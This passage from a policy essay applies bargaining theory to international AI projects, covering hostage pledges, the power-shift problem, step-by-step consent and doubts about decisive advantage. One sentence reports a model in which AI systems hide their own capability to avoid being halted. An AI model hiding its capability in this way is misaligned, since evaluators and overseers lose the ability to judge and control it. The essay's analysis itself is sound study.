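If B would lose 20 from war and 200 from domination, it attacks once the risk of domination exceeds 10%. At a 5% risk, B's average loss from waiting is 10, so it waits. At 15%, the average loss is 30, so it attacks. Elections can quickly push the risk above 10%. If each new government has a 4% chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one of the next three will be is about 12%.

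A higher limit can mean that B's position has worsened. If B becomes so weak that it would lose 100 by resisting A, the limit rises to 50%. B tolerates a much greater danger because resisting has become worse.

Patell and Guest point out that no official has ever held this kind of power, so past behavior is weak evidence of how anyone would use it. They suggest ongoing diplomacy, which would give B newer evidence of A's intentions, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. A law giving Congress that role would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill that never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. A short attack with AI-run weapons might meet neither condition.

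A government may also gain from reneging when its country does not. Powell shows that leaders may choose a costly war if winning would help them stay in power. Leaders could renege on an AI project for the same reason. Suppose the party in office in country A takes 80% of the country's benefits for its supporters and leaves the opposition 20%. If A keeps the agreement, it gains $100 billion and the governing party has a 50% chance of staying in office, so the party can expect $50 billion for its supporters. If A reneges, it gains only $90 billion, but control of the AI raises the party's chance of staying in office to 75%, so the party can expect $58.5 billion. A pledge based on the country's gain from reneging would be too small to deter this party.

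### A fixed pledge against a growing gain

The most serious objection to hostages in AI is that the gain from reneging can grow to exceed the value of the pledge as the project succeeds, a weakness already noted in cash bonds. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

Suppose A's gain from reneging starts at $60 billion and doubles every year, while the chance of forfeiture stays at 60%. A pledge of $100 billion is just large enough to deter A on the first day, and a pledge of $200 billion is enough for a year. Each tenfold increase in a fixed pledge adds only about 3.3 years, so $1 trillion is enough for about that long. If the project took ten years to reach AGI, the pledge would have to be about $100 trillion, comparable to the world's annual economic output.

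Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic about agreements between two rivals. In their model, breaking the agreement restarts an AI race. They suppose that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and that the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both sides. A state then gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe occurs, is above 74%. Fast detection can keep that chance well below 74%.

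This result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to about 56%. The model also assumes a rival that can still race. If the partners have shut down their programs and nobody else is close, the leader may be almost certain to win. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, it would then keep the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above a third.

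### Pledges that grow with the project

One answer is to increase the pledge as the gain from reneging grows. A can refuse an increase, so each one has to come early. If A's gain has already risen to $120 billion and its pledge is still $100 billion, A does better to renege than to pledge more, because it expects to lose only $60 billion.

The pledge therefore has to cover the gain A will have just before the next payment. If the gain doubles every year and A adds to its pledge once a year, A has to pledge $200 billion at the start instead of $100 billion. If A adds to its pledge every three months, $119 billion is enough. The partners would still need to forecast the project's progress, and an unexpected breakthrough between two payments could leave the pledge too small.

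Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proposes a more fundamental answer to Powell, which is that a rising state can negotiate over the sources of its future strength as well as over the benefits. In the model, a state that can give up enough of these sources never has to fight, however large the power shift would otherwise be. For an AI project, this could mean placing a fixed share of all new compute outside the leader's control, so that the leader never becomes strong enough to profit from reneging.

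States have made such bargains before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies, which led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. The authority could fine violators but could not physically stop a government. Chadefaux argues that its monitoring would still have given early warning of rearmament, without holding back Germany's economy as the Treaty of Versailles had done. The naval treaty was less durable, as Japan gave notice of its withdrawal in 1934 and was free of the limits two years later.

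Chadefaux also explains when this kind of bargain fails. A state cannot hand over experience or knowledge as it can ships. Some capabilities come in large jumps, such as a first nuclear weapon, so a state cannot give up just the right amount. Money and economic growth are also useful in peacetime, and a state may refuse to give up so much prosperity to reassure its neighbors. AI has all three problems. The leader's researchers would remember what they had learned, a breakthrough could come suddenly, and the same model might design both medicines and weapons. Compute is the easiest part to divide, so pledging more of it over time is a more promising approach than agreeing to give up knowledge.

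### Renewing the agreement at each step

The members could also divide the project into steps and require every partner's consent before each one. The expiring chip licenses described earlier could enforce this rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc can make frontier chips alone. The leader would then need its partners for each new generation of chips.

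Small steps can keep a partnership from breaking down without protecting the weaker side. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which each concession makes the rising state slightly stronger. If there are no sudden jumps in power, the two states never fight. The rising state keeps demanding a little more, each time as much as the other will accept rather than fight. A partner in an AI project could likewise approve every step and still end up with very little.

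A partner is better protected if it can actually stop the next step. Mohseni models a weaker party that can halt progress and keep its present share. Suppose B, the weaker party, now gets 40 and A gets 60. The next step would increase the total to 200, but it would also make A strong enough to leave B with only 20. B therefore refuses and keeps its 40, but both sides miss a better deal, such as 80 for B and 120 for A. This gives A a reason to offer a new pledge that would guarantee B more than 40.

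Steps based on capability also give A a reason to hide how good its AI is. In Mohseni's model, the AI systems hide their own capability, and even well-meaning ones may do so if they expect to be halted. The same calculation could apply to A's government. If continuing is worth 100 to the government and evaluators have a 40% chance of noticing the deception, hiding is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 60. Basing some of the steps on compute, which inspectors can count, would make the deception harder.

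### Forfeiture before dominance is complete

If the partners respond early, A's gain from reneging is still uncertain. Suppose dominance is worth $600 billion to A, and a breach carries a 60% chance of losing the $400 billion in assets it has pledged, for an expected loss of $240 billion. If the partners can respond when A has only a 30% chance of achieving dominance, its expected gain is $180 billion, and it keeps the agreement. If they would respond only when that chance had reached 95%, its expected gain is $570 billion, and it reneges.

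The agreement could therefore treat preparations as breaches, such as moving pledged chips home, turning inspectors away or starting a large training run without approval. But such acts may have innocent explanations, so false alarms become more likely. If an honest A had a 20% chance of losing its pledge, reneging would raise that chance by only 40 percentage points. The pledge would then be worth $160 billion as a deterrent, less than the $180 billion gain. The partners would need to count only preparations that happen early and are hard to mistake for anything else.

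### Doubt about whether dominance is possible

Patell and Guest's hardest case assumes that A will certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think real governments would be much less sure. B may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, that A will get it first, or that A would use it to destroy B's independence.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would get it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that A would then exploit it. This makes the risk 15%, above the 10% limit in the earlier example. A pledge that would deter half of the governments that would otherwise exploit the advantage reduces the risk to 7.5%, so B can hold back. A pledge may therefore be useful even if it would not restrain the most aggressive governments.

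A also has less reason to renege if it doubts it would win. If A has only a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $600 billion, its expected gain is $60 billion, so the original $100 billion pledge is enough to deter it. A may also think its lead would be temporary. Patell and Guest note that a commitment then has to last only until other states catch up.

These doubts are unlikely to last if the project succeeds, and they protect some states better than others. To dominate a country with nuclear weapons, A would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level. If A is the United States, China has more reason to think this impossible than Canada or Japan, which depend on A for nuclear protection.

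### If the leader can retake or replace its pledge

A leader with very powerful AI might take its assets back by force or quickly build new ones. Data centers abroad would still have some value as hostages if the holder could destroy them in time, because the leader would have to wait for replacements.

The delay in replacing destroyed chips matters more when a rival is close behind. A leader that needs six months to replace its chips could lose its lead to a rival four months behind, but it has time to rebuild if nobody else is within three years. MacAskill wants the international project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. With that monopoly, destroying the leader's data centers would also hurt it less.

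The partners' control of the supply chain is harder to take by force, because a state that captured ASML's factory would still need its engineers and thousands of suppliers. That control would not protect the partners from a leader that had learned to make lithography machines itself.

Benefits that B has already received are safer than promised ones. A cannot undo medical discoveries that B has published, and B can keep using a working model that it holds on its own chips, although a dominant A could threaten B's own data centers too. A pledge that will eventually become worthless can still be useful if it lasts until B has received enough. This favors early deliveries to B over a promise of a larger share later.

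Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make domination impossible rather than deter it, which they call *foreclosure guarantees*. For example, A's AI systems might refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or to build successors without the same restriction. There would be no pledge for A to take back. But developers cannot yet train AI to refuse reliably, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply reverse some of this training. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret systems without the restriction. Even if the method worked, a mistake in a rule that every later system had to preserve could become permanent.

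If B expects the leader to become too powerful for any pledge to bind it, and these other protections look too weak, Powell's argument suggests that B should act while it still has alternatives. B could close its program in stages, and only as it received working models and chips of its own. Keeping duplicate staff and data centers would make the project somewhat less efficient, but B could cope better if A reneged.
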